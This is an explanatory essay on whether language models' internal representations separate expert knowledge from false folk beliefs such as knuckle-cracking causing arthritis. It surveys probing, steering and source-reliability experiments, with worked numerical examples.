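# Whether language models distinguish reliable expert knowledge from folk belief in their internal representations

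## What the question means and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its training material mixes research papers, encyclopedias, forum threads and rumour, and the training procedure scores predictions of rumours and research findings in the same way. The numbers a model computes while it reads a sentence may still distinguish reliable claims from merely believed ones. Expert knowledge here means claims backed by the methods and agreement of a specialist field. A folk belief is a claim that many non-specialists hold without that backing. Folk beliefs may be true, but the false ones are the hard cases for this question.

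The idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis is such a case. In Scripps' *Cracking Your Knuckles*, the hand surgeon Kalpit Shah counts it among the most common misconceptions he hears. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis*, deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano (2011) surveyed 215 people aged 50 to 89 who had a recent X-ray of the right hand. Of those with osteoarthritis, the form of arthritis in which cartilage thins, 18.0% cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without it, a gap that chance easily explains. The risk also did not rise with "crack-years", the daily frequency of the habit multiplied by its duration. The sample included only people who had been given a hand X-ray for some reason, and Cleveland Clinic calls the research on the habit thin. The expert position is therefore that nobody has found harm, which is weaker than proof that the habit is safe.

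Language models have repeated folk beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the model's training text. The answer alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 lacked better information or had it and still produced the familiar continuation, so finding out requires examining the model's internal representations.

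### Four properties that usually travel together

A model could represent at least four things about the knuckle claim: its truth, its commonness (how often people write it), its endorsement (whether a given kind of speaker would accept it), and its provenance (where it appeared in the training data). Endorsement varies by speaker, since a rheumatologist would reject the claim but the mothers whom deWeber mentioned to The Columbian "always assumed" it.

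These properties do not always occur together. The article by deWeber and colleagues, published in a medical journal, includes the knuckle claim but presents it as an urban legend. A model that marked every assertion in a medical journal as sound would get this one wrong, because the claim appears in an expert source that does not endorse it.

These four properties usually occur together, though. "Paris is in France" is true, common, acceptable to nearly everyone and present in every sort of source, so a signal inside the model that tracks any one of the four will look like a signal for all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers keep running into this problem because they need settled, unambiguous claims to test for truth. On settled claims, truth coincides with being easy to verify online, with what most Westerners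 believe and with what scientists accept. More data of the same kind does not help because, as Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, only examples on which two labels disagree can show which one a measurement follows.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a clear case of this disagreement between truth and probability. For sentences that place a city in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still rated "France" the most likely country, so the probable sentence was false.

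The informative cases for distinguishing expert knowledge from folk belief are popular falsehoods, truths that few people write down, and claims that one group accepts and another rejects. Truth is much harder to separate from *expert* endorsement, because the labels in these experiments come from expert sources. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true by a standard close to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. A signal that matches such labels could reflect either truth or what specialists accept, and only claims on which the specialists were wrong could distinguish the two.

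### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During training, the model receives the opening of a passage and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a good model assigns most of the probability to "Louisiana" and very little to "banana". The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text without checking whether any passage is true. Chat models go through a further phase in which people rate answers and training favours the higher-rated ones. This phase can reward true answers, but it can also reward false answers that the raters believe.

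Herrmann and Levinstein argue that some critics confuse a system's goal with its means when they conclude that a system built to predict sequences cannot know anything. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model may likewise predict a pharmacology textbook better if it represents the pharmacology correctly. But the same model will also predict a forum on home remedies better if it represents the folk beliefs accurately, which complicates the search for a marker of truth.

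A language model turns text into output probabilities through a series of computing steps called layers. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Because it holds thousands of numbers, it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers who want to study a whole statement usually take the hidden state at its last token. They also have to choose a layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared the distance between true and false statements with the scatter within each group at every layer, and chose the layer where the ratio of distance to scatter was highest.

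### Linear probes, with a worked example

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off hidden states by a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b sets the cut-off. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The probe's only input is h, and fitting the probe changes w and b but not the model.

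There are several ways to find w. Logistic regression, the usual choice, searches for the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means: average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract,

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

which gives an arrow from the middle of the false group to the middle of the true group. If true and false statements separate along that arrow, it is a truth direction.

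Suppose hidden states held only two numbers. The values below are invented, and b places the cut-off halfway between the two averages.

| Statement | True? | Common? | h | Score, probe fitted on rows 1 and 4 | Score, probe fitted on all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis makes joints painful | yes | yes | (3, 5) | 10 | 2 |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | no | yes | (1, 5) | 6 | −2 |
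| Hand osteoarthritis runs in families | yes | no | (3, 1) | −6 | 2 |
| Cracking your knuckles causes cataracts | no | no | (1, 1) | −10 | −2 |

A researcher who fits a probe on only the first and last statements gets w = (3, 5) − (1, 1) = (2, 4) and b = −16. This probe classifies both of those statements correctly but gets the other two wrong. The knuckle claim scores 2×1 + 4×5 − 16 = 6, which means "true", and the family claim scores −6, which means "false". The probe has mostly learned how common a statement is. Fitting on all four statements gives averages of (3, 3) and (1, 3), so w = (2, 0) and b = −4, and the probe classifies all four correctly. If the researcher labels the same four points common or rare instead, the method gives w = (0, 4). The hidden states contain both properties, and the choice of examples and labels determines which one the probe picks up.

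Studies usually report a probe's success as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The probe fitted on two statements puts three of the four true–false pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.75. The better probe orders all four correctly, for an AUC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank cases backwards, which differs from guessing because, as Jayabahu notes, reversing the scores turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*. On the two middle rows alone, where truth and commonness differ, the first probe has an AUC of 0. An average over a test set with few such rows would hide this failure.

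With thousands of dimensions available, a probe might also find a pattern unrelated to what the model has learned. Bao and colleagues checked this by fitting probes to a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Four kinds of probe reached AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. All four reached 1.0 with the trained weights, so the pattern came from training.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

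A high AUC does not establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its success shows only a correlation between hidden states and a property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates the problem with artificial data. Its probes recovered a property well above chance even when that property was random noise with respect to the model's task.

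Steering directly tests whether the model uses a direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, or removes the direction, then runs the remaining layers and looks for a change in the output. In the invented example, adding (2, 0) to the knuckle claim moves it from (1, 5) to (3, 5), the position of a true and common statement. If the model relies on that direction, it should become more likely to warn people against cracking their knuckles. If its answers stay the same, either the probe found a direction the model doesn't use, or the model can reach the answer another way.

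A related technique copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge whether Chicago is in Canada, then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing states over the statement's last word and full stop pushed the verdict from false towards true. This is evidence that the model uses those states when the prompt asks for a verdict on truth, but a model giving health advice hasn't been asked for one.

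The other danger, shown in the table, is that a probe has learned a property that tends to occur with the intended one. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had fitted on sentences without negation. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they introduced negated sentences. The labels can also mislead. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with two outcomes must label every statement true or false, including contested claims and claims about things absent from the training data. Such a probe will also label the many folk beliefs that concern matters on which experts have no settled view.

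A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer does not show that the model is lying. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), the model favours "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe marks that answer as incorrect. In the two older models tested, most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were rare on two of the three question sets.

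### A standard for the evidence

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like. They come in degrees, and no single one suffices.

Accuracy requires the values read off the hidden states to be mostly right on questions where the model should be expected to have the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Coherence requires the values to fit together, so that a claim and its negation get opposite verdicts and two wordings of the same claim get the same one. Coherence helps tell the four properties apart because a claim and its negation can both be common and can both appear in medical journals, but they cannot both be true. It is less useful for distinguishing truth from endorsement, since the opinions of an imagined rheumatologist are about as coherent as the facts.

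Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects. Without it, a probe fitted on geography can't be relied on for medicine. Use requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then advises someone heading into the rain to take a newspaper rather than an umbrella, the representation was functioning as a belief.

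Recent papers suggest that language models will, at most, partly meet the criteria for belief, such as coherence and uniformity. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact probabilistic coherence in hidden states and measures approximate coherence instead. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general truth directions exist alongside directions that work in only one domain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines a model's answers rather than its internal representations. It infers a degree of belief from those answers, uses it to predict further answers, and concludes that the notion of belief usefully describes highly capable models. This is a reason to take talk of belief seriously, but a model that had only learned what its audience accepts could be just as predictable.

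There are three competing views of what language models learn in training. The first is that they learn which sources are reliable, by sorting text into personas (types of speaker with characteristic beliefs and style) and representing some of them as truthful. The second is that they learn style and consistency, so they give more weight to claims that sound scholarly or agree with other text, regardless of how accurate the source has been. The third is that they learn what each kind of speaker would say, such as a rheumatologist or a worried parent, without representing either answer as the correct one.

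## The case that models learn which sources to trust

A model can predict other text better if it has learned which sources are usually right. A medical reference work and a forum on home remedies disagree about many things, and the case reports, textbooks and news stories that the model is later trained on will tend to agree with one of them. Because training reduces prediction error, it should lead the model to learn which one. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) compare a Wikipedia article, which probably helps in predicting a wide range of text, with a post on the message board 4chan, which probably helps less.

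A model can learn which sources to trust without anyone labeling statements as true. Accurate accounts of the same world agree with one another, while errors can differ in many ways. A more accurate source therefore agrees more with text its writers never saw.

### What knowing the source is worth

Suppose the reference work and the forum give different answers to 100 questions. Later text, which doesn't name its source, repeats the reference work's answer to 90 of them and the forum's answer to the other 10. The model has already processed both answers to each question and must assign each answer a probability. Its error in bits is −log₂(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the answer that appears.

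| Probability given to the reference's version | Average error per matter |
|---|---|
| 50% (no view of the sources) | 1.00 bits |
| 90% (matches the reference's record) | 0.47 bits |
| 99% (trusts the reference too much) | 0.68 bits |
| 10% (trusts the forum instead) | 3.00 bits |

The second row comes from 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469. Learning how often the reference is right saves 0.53 bits per matter compared with having no view. The best policy is to give the reference's claims a probability of 90%, which matches its record.

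This calculation does not depend on which version is true. If later text had repeated the forum's version 90 times, the same calculation would favor trusting the forum. That could easily happen with a false folk belief, because the people who hold it also write. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can look well supported simply because they are prevalent. The best case for source learning is therefore that later text agrees with expert sources on most topics, and that the model extends the resulting trust to the few topics where the popular belief is wrong.

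The benefit also arises only when the model predicts later text. When the model first reads a new claim, training scores how well it predicts the claim's words, and that score doesn't depend on whether the model later treats the claim as true. So an incentive to learn about sources doesn't prove that a model will learn more from the reliable ones.

### Two tags with different records

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with aliases. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, by training it further on a smaller set of text about 4,000 famous people. The text included questions about each person's gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, with a random string in place of the name. Separate documents, which the researchers call definitions, linked strings to names. Each consisted of a tag, the string and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".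 The tag, here "qwerty", was also a random string, so the model had no reason from earlier training to trust or distrust it.

In the first stage, definitions under the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers, while definitions under the unreliable tag never did. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra under the reliable tag, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Under the unreliable tag, abc might be defined as Socrates while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were in different documents, so the model could learn whether a tag was reliable only by connecting documents.

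The second stage contained only definitions, and this time all of them were correct. They introduced new people under new strings, half with the reliable tag and half with the unreliable one. When the researchers then asked about these people, the model answered more questions correctly about those introduced with the reliable tag. In the paper's illustration, a definition with the unreliable tag identifies qwe as Curie, but when asked what qwe did, the model answers "King" rather than "Scientist". Ordinary training had changed how the model learned afterwards, although nobody had designed it to do so. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning.

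The researchers describe the differences as small but significant, and they repeated the experiment 20 times with fresh tags, strings and groupings. The model learned to predict the words of both sets of definitions about equally well, so it had not skipped the unreliable ones, but it used them less when answering questions. The gap widened when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string.

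Further tests varied how often each tag was right. When both were right half the time, the tag made no difference, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. The more the tags differed in reliability, the more they affected what the model absorbed. At 95% reliability, the tag outweighed the evidence, and the model absorbed wrong definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than correct definitions under the mostly unreliable one. A model that treated medical sources this way would settle most disputes correctly, but it would also keep an expert source's mistakes despite good evidence from other sources.

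In one control, the model answered direct questions about names better when the definitions carried a third tag, which it had never seen, than when they carried the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain why. Perhaps the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. However, when the researchers merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag led to better answers than the new one.

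The effect appeared in several models and kinds of data. It became noticeable in Pythia models at about one billion parameters and grew with size, and it also appeared in GPT-Neo, LLaMA2-7B and T5-3B. It also occurred with questions about films and books. A small model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training on human text. An image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels as the tag, showed it as well. But the effect depended heavily on word order, which varies in real prose. It appeared reliably only when the person's name came last, in line with the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

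### How a record could change later learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both operate. The first depends on the gradient that training computes for each document, which is the direction in which to adjust every weight to reduce the error on that document. If the gradient for a definition points the same way as the gradient for the questions about that person, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the second-stage definitions, the researchers found that the gradients of definitions and questions were more closely aligned under the reliable tag.

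Why the gradients align is less clear. One possible cause is training in small batches, which is known to favour solutions in which the gradients of different documents agree. The effect weakened as the batches grew and effectively disappeared when one batch held nearly all the data. But general performance fell as well, so the researchers do not treat this as conclusive.

Under the other proposal, selective retrieval, the model stores definitions from the two tags in slightly different places in its weights and learns to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are stored. To test a simple version of this, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's hidden states as it processed a question about that alias. The probe did no better than chance with the standard word order, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The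 failure with the standard order is only some evidence that the hidden states lack information about the tag, but it makes it unlikely that the model retrieves a fact's tag when it answers.

A model could learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones without marking each fact as reliable. A researcher looking for a "came from an expert" label in the hidden states might then find nothing, even though expert sources had shaped what the model learned.

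More intuitively, the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description helpful but don't count it as an explanation, because nothing in either training stage rewards the model for applying those meanings to new people. When they trained a fresh model on the second-stage definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" as the tags, it answered questions about names better after "is" definitions than after "is not" definitions, but showed no such advantage on questions about attributes such as a person's country.

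### TechNews and BusinessNews

A second experiment closely resembles the case of the reference work and the forum. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3-175B, a much larger model, on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. These were the model's only evidence about which outlet was reliable.

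The researchers set TechNews's reliability, the share of unlabelled descriptions that matched it, at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, with BusinessNews matching the rest, and then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did. The model gave TechNews's version 60% of the time when TechNews was 50% reliable, 92% at 75%, 100% at 90% and 98% at 100%. At 75% reliability, it therefore chose TechNews more often than TechNews had been right. This is sensible when the model must give one answer, because the more reliable source is more likely to be right about each new chatbot.

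The result is much cleaner than the one with aliases, but the test is also easier because the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to act as the more reliable source had described, their early results were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference to an explanation, in which the hypothesis that a source is reliable would explain why its claims match other text in the training data.

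### Grouping speakers by truthfulness

Real text comes from far more than two sources, and no single source is right about everything. A model that kept a separate record for each would have little evidence about sources that rarely appeared in its training data. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group speakers instead. A public health agency and a broadcaster such as the BBC may be truthful about different subjects, but they share features such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts. The model can use those features to form a truthful persona, and others to form an untruthful one. It then infers from the opening of a text which persona is speaking and continues the text in that persona.

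Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a domain accept, so their paper bears directly on expert knowledge. They describe untruthful text as plausible, incorrect and present in the training data, which is also a good description of false folk beliefs.

The researchers first tested Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on questions about common misconceptions from *TruthfulQA*. They recorded its hidden states as it processed each question, then used another model to judge whether its answer was truthful. A linear probe trained on the question's hidden states predicted that judgment with an F1 of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The probe performed at chance on the instruction that precedes every question and improved as the question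 went on. It beat chance in five of the six largest topic categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone.

Before the model writes the first word of an answer, its hidden states therefore indicate whether the answer is likely to be truthful. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, so the signal need not be a judgement about the claim. A question that takes a superstition for granted resembles text in which the next speaker also believes it.

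Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning | *TruthfulQA*, automatic judge | *TruthfulQA*, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
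| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |

Training on a fifth of the questions produced the full improvement in truthfulness. The model also became more truthful on whole categories that the researchers had kept out of training. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. These results are consistent with the model already having better answers available and needing training only to shift it towards the truthful persona.

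But the gain nearly vanished on the separate set of misconceptions, where the rise from 54.2% to 59.4% was well within the margins of error of about ten percentage points either way. Joshi and colleagues also point out that "no" is often the right answer in *TruthfulQA*, so the model may have learned to reject the premises of questions. The fall after untruthful fine-tuning did carry over to the separate set of misconceptions. Fine-tuning seems to have moved Alpaca towards folk belief in general more easily than towards expert knowledge in general.

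### Arithmetic with honest and dishonest speakers

To test whether groups of speakers in the training data cause this behaviour, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations that each began with a symbol for the speaker. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). In one version of the data, two speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time on every operator, and two others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, the speakers were truthful on different operators, so no group was generally truthful.

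The researchers fitted probes on half the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes predicted truthful answers better when the data contained a truthful group. In a related test, the model had to predict how some speakers would use a fourth operator from their use of three others. When the data contained truthful and untruthful groups, it predicted true answers for truthful speakers and false answers for untruthful ones. Without those groups, it predicted mostly false answers even for the most truthful speaker, because the speaker most similar to that one happened to be wrong about the fourth operator.

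If real models work this way, a model could trust a medical journal's claim even if its training data contained little other evidence about it, because the journal resembles other accurate sources. For the same reason, it could trust an inaccurate source that resembles accurate ones. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features define the truthful group in a real model, and a preference for formal text alone would produce a similar grouping.

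Just before the small model answered, probes could read the true result from its hidden state with at least 92% accuracy, compared with under 48% for the result of an unrelated operation. They could also read the false result with 79% to 96% accuracy, compared with about 25%. This held for both truthful and untruthful speakers. The model apparently computed both answers and then chose the one that suited the speaker. Expert knowledge may therefore be detectable even when a model gives a folk answer, although a model that only tracked what each speaker would say would also need both answers.

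### A one-layer model of truth

The equations came with a speaker symbol that the model could associate with reliability, but a truth signal can also arise without one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

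The cited evidence from real text comes from annotated news articles in which about 2.1% of event mentions were labeled "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did *not* take place would also be labeled "certainly false", so the figures support the assumption only indirectly.

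Their artificial text consists of sequences with two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random. By the time the model reaches "Japan", it has seen whether France came with the right capital, which tells it whether to expect "Tokyo" or a random word. With many possible attributes, knowing this reduces the error on the last word by

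H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has one layer, which averages information from the words so far. Each word adds certain quantities to the running hidden state and subtracts others. After training, "France" adds its stored capital, Paris, and subtracts itself. A capital does the reverse, adding its country and subtracting itself. With equal strengths, a true pair cancels out:

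(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

A false pair, such as France with Rome, leaves a remainder:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome) = Paris − France + Italy − Rome

The remainder makes the hidden state longer. Suppose, ignoring the averaging, that each of the remainder's four terms adds 1 to the state's squared length and the rest of the state contributes 2. The state then has length √2, or about 1.41, after a true pair and √6, or about 2.45, after a false one. The model then applies layer normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to the same length. A component that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 after the true pair and 0.41 after the false one.

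After the rescaling, a linear probe can separate true from false with a cut-off between those two values. It could not do so before, because each false pair leaves its remainder in a different direction. The rescaling also preserves more of the component for Tokyo after a true pair, so when the model reaches "Japan", it predicts Tokyo with more confidence. After a false pair, it spreads probability more evenly across possible answers.

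Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a fuller one-layer model, in which the word representations and the attention between words could also change, on data with 99% true sequences. The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. A higher share of true sequences delayed the second phase, and with no false sequences this model never reached it. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same two phases.

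The order makes sense, since a model can't detect that "France, Rome" is wrong until it has learned "France, Paris". But this dependence is a weakness when it comes to folk belief, because "true" in this model means the attribute that the training data usually pairs with a subject. If most text pairs knuckle cracking with arthritis, the same mechanism would store arthritis as the expected consequence and flag the hand surgeon's correction as a mismatch. Such a signal would favour experts only where the model had stored their version.

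### From artificial sources to real ones

All of these experiments simplify the sources. A random tag that is always accurate is much easier to learn about than a newspaper that is reliable on medicine but not on diet. Most of the models were small, and most of the learning took place in fine-tuning, where a few thousand similar examples can teach a rule that a model would miss in more varied training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toys and leave testing on real training data to future work. Training with web addresses in front of documents is closer to ordinary training, but it supplies a label that a model would otherwise have to infer.

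There is evidence for the truth direction in larger models. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, complete a factual sentence that followed either true or false sentences. The model gave the correct word a probability about 4.5 times lower after false sentences than after true ones. Steering the hidden states towards the true end of the truth direction tended to raise that probability again, even with the false sentences still in place, so the direction affects the model's predictions.

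They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its original training on web text. For each copy, they measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how accurately a linear probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
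| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improved as the model memorised facts, without the long delay seen in the one-layer model. The untrained model's 0.38 gives an idea of the noise, since the probe had nothing to detect there. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. So a truth signal does emerge in ordinary training, but probably through a different mechanism. The false statements in these tests were facts with the wrong attribute swapped in, which few people believe, so the tests can't show how the signal responds to popular mistakes.

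Evidence about real, named sources is mixed. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, found that the way models treated different sources implied a ranking close to its authors' own judgements of quality, though all the models were far from perfect at applying it. Models might learn such a ranking from the sources' track records or from text that praises some outlets and mocks others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often each source's name appears in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in several large text collections. The counts didn't match the models' preferences. This is weak evidence against the idea that models copy reputations from text, because one phrase is a crude measure and the models' actual training data is not public.

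The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from fine-tuning on false documents. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that stated a claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to believe the claim. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even with documents presented as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. After training on one such claim, models judged that the singer Ed Sheeran would easily win a 100-metre race. Even with specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was 39.9%.

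If ordinary training had taught these models to discount conspiracy websites while learning, that label should have protected them. The experiment with tags showed a milder version of the same failure. During the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model absorbed some of the unreliable definitions even though they clashed with the answers, probably because the string and the name appeared side by side. Learning which source to trust reduced how much false information the model absorbed but did not keep it out entirely.

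Some kinds of source cue may affect learning more than others. In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, a user called gabeorosan fine-tuned models on false documents with different framings. Plainly stating that the document was false had little effect. Attributing it to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny the claim, significantly reduced how much the model believed the claim. These experiments are unreviewed, but they suggest that models may respond during learning to source cues common in ordinary text, even when an explicit warning has little effect.

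## The case that models learn style and consistency instead

Most documents in a training set carry no information about how accurate their source has been. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that models are also typically trained without information about where the documents came from. But every document has a style, and its claims can be compared with those in other documents. If style and consistency guide what a model learns, it will favour text that is formal, well spelled and in line with most other text. Such text is often reliable, since newspapers and reference works employ editors. But a well-written article that repeats a common mistake has the same features, so the model would learn the mistake.

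This view overlaps with the idea that models learn which sources are reliable, because a model's only evidence of a source's reliability is its agreement with other text. The two views' predictions differ for a source that sounds reputable but has a poor record. A model should discount such a source if it has learned the record, but not if it relies on style.

### Biographies that contradict each other

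Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a model favors one writing style over another by giving it two conflicting versions of the same person's life. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two sets of details, with a different birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer in each. They then wrote the two versions in different styles. In their examples, a newspaper-style biography has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012, and a novel-style one has her born in Paris in 1803. Each version appeared in five differently worded biographies, so neither was more common.

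The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of each version. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the first style's version got the higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 |
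| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling over poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media over novel | 50.2 |

On average, the model favoured formal styles over casual ones only slightly, but the preference varied a lot. It favoured correct spelling in 74.5% of the comparisons on birth dates and only 48.1% of those on majors. When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured newspapers over novels in 64.8% of comparisons, so it wasn't simply favouring the biographies that resembled the test statements. In separate runs without contradictions, the model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles and ended up more accurate.

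The score of 50.3 is the most relevant to expert knowledge. LLaMA2-7B favoured formal text over casual text, but it did not favour scientific reports over newspapers. Such a preference would help the model discount a rumour on social media, but not the same rumour repeated in a well-written health column.

When Li and colleagues ran the comparison between newspapers and social media on Pythia models of several sizes, larger models favoured newspapers more strongly, with Pythia-6.9B reaching 77.3%. Three other models of about seven billion parameters, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, scored between 57.2% and 60.7%, so training data or methods probably matter as well as size.

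### Creating and reversing a preference

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because, in ordinary training data, it agrees more with the rest of the text. To test this with a feature that had no earlier associations for the model, they wrote conflicting biographies of the same people, each opening with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added biographies in neutral wording that supported one group's version or the other's. For the rest, the training data contained only the two conflicting biographies, and the researchers measured the model's preference between them.

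When the two groups had equal support, the preference score stayed close to 50. As the balance shifted towards one group, the model increasingly favoured that group's account of people for whom it had no other evidence. The same happened when every biography cited "Global News" and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The model had to compare numbers to tell those groups apart, so it wasn't just memorising a list of names.

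This result resembles the implicit meta-learning that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with random tags, and both views predict it. The more telling experiment applied the method to style. Without extra evidence, the model strongly favoured the newspaper's version over the novel's. The preference disappeared when neutral biographies supported the two equally, and it reversed when nine biographies supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's.

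The model therefore seems to use formality as a proxy for agreement with other text, and it stopped relying on formality when the two no longer went together. This counts against the crudest form of this view, that models simply favor formal prose, but supports the claim about consistency. Consistency had nothing to do with truth in this setting, because the people were fictional, so no version of their lives was correct and the "majority" version was only the one that more biographies repeated.

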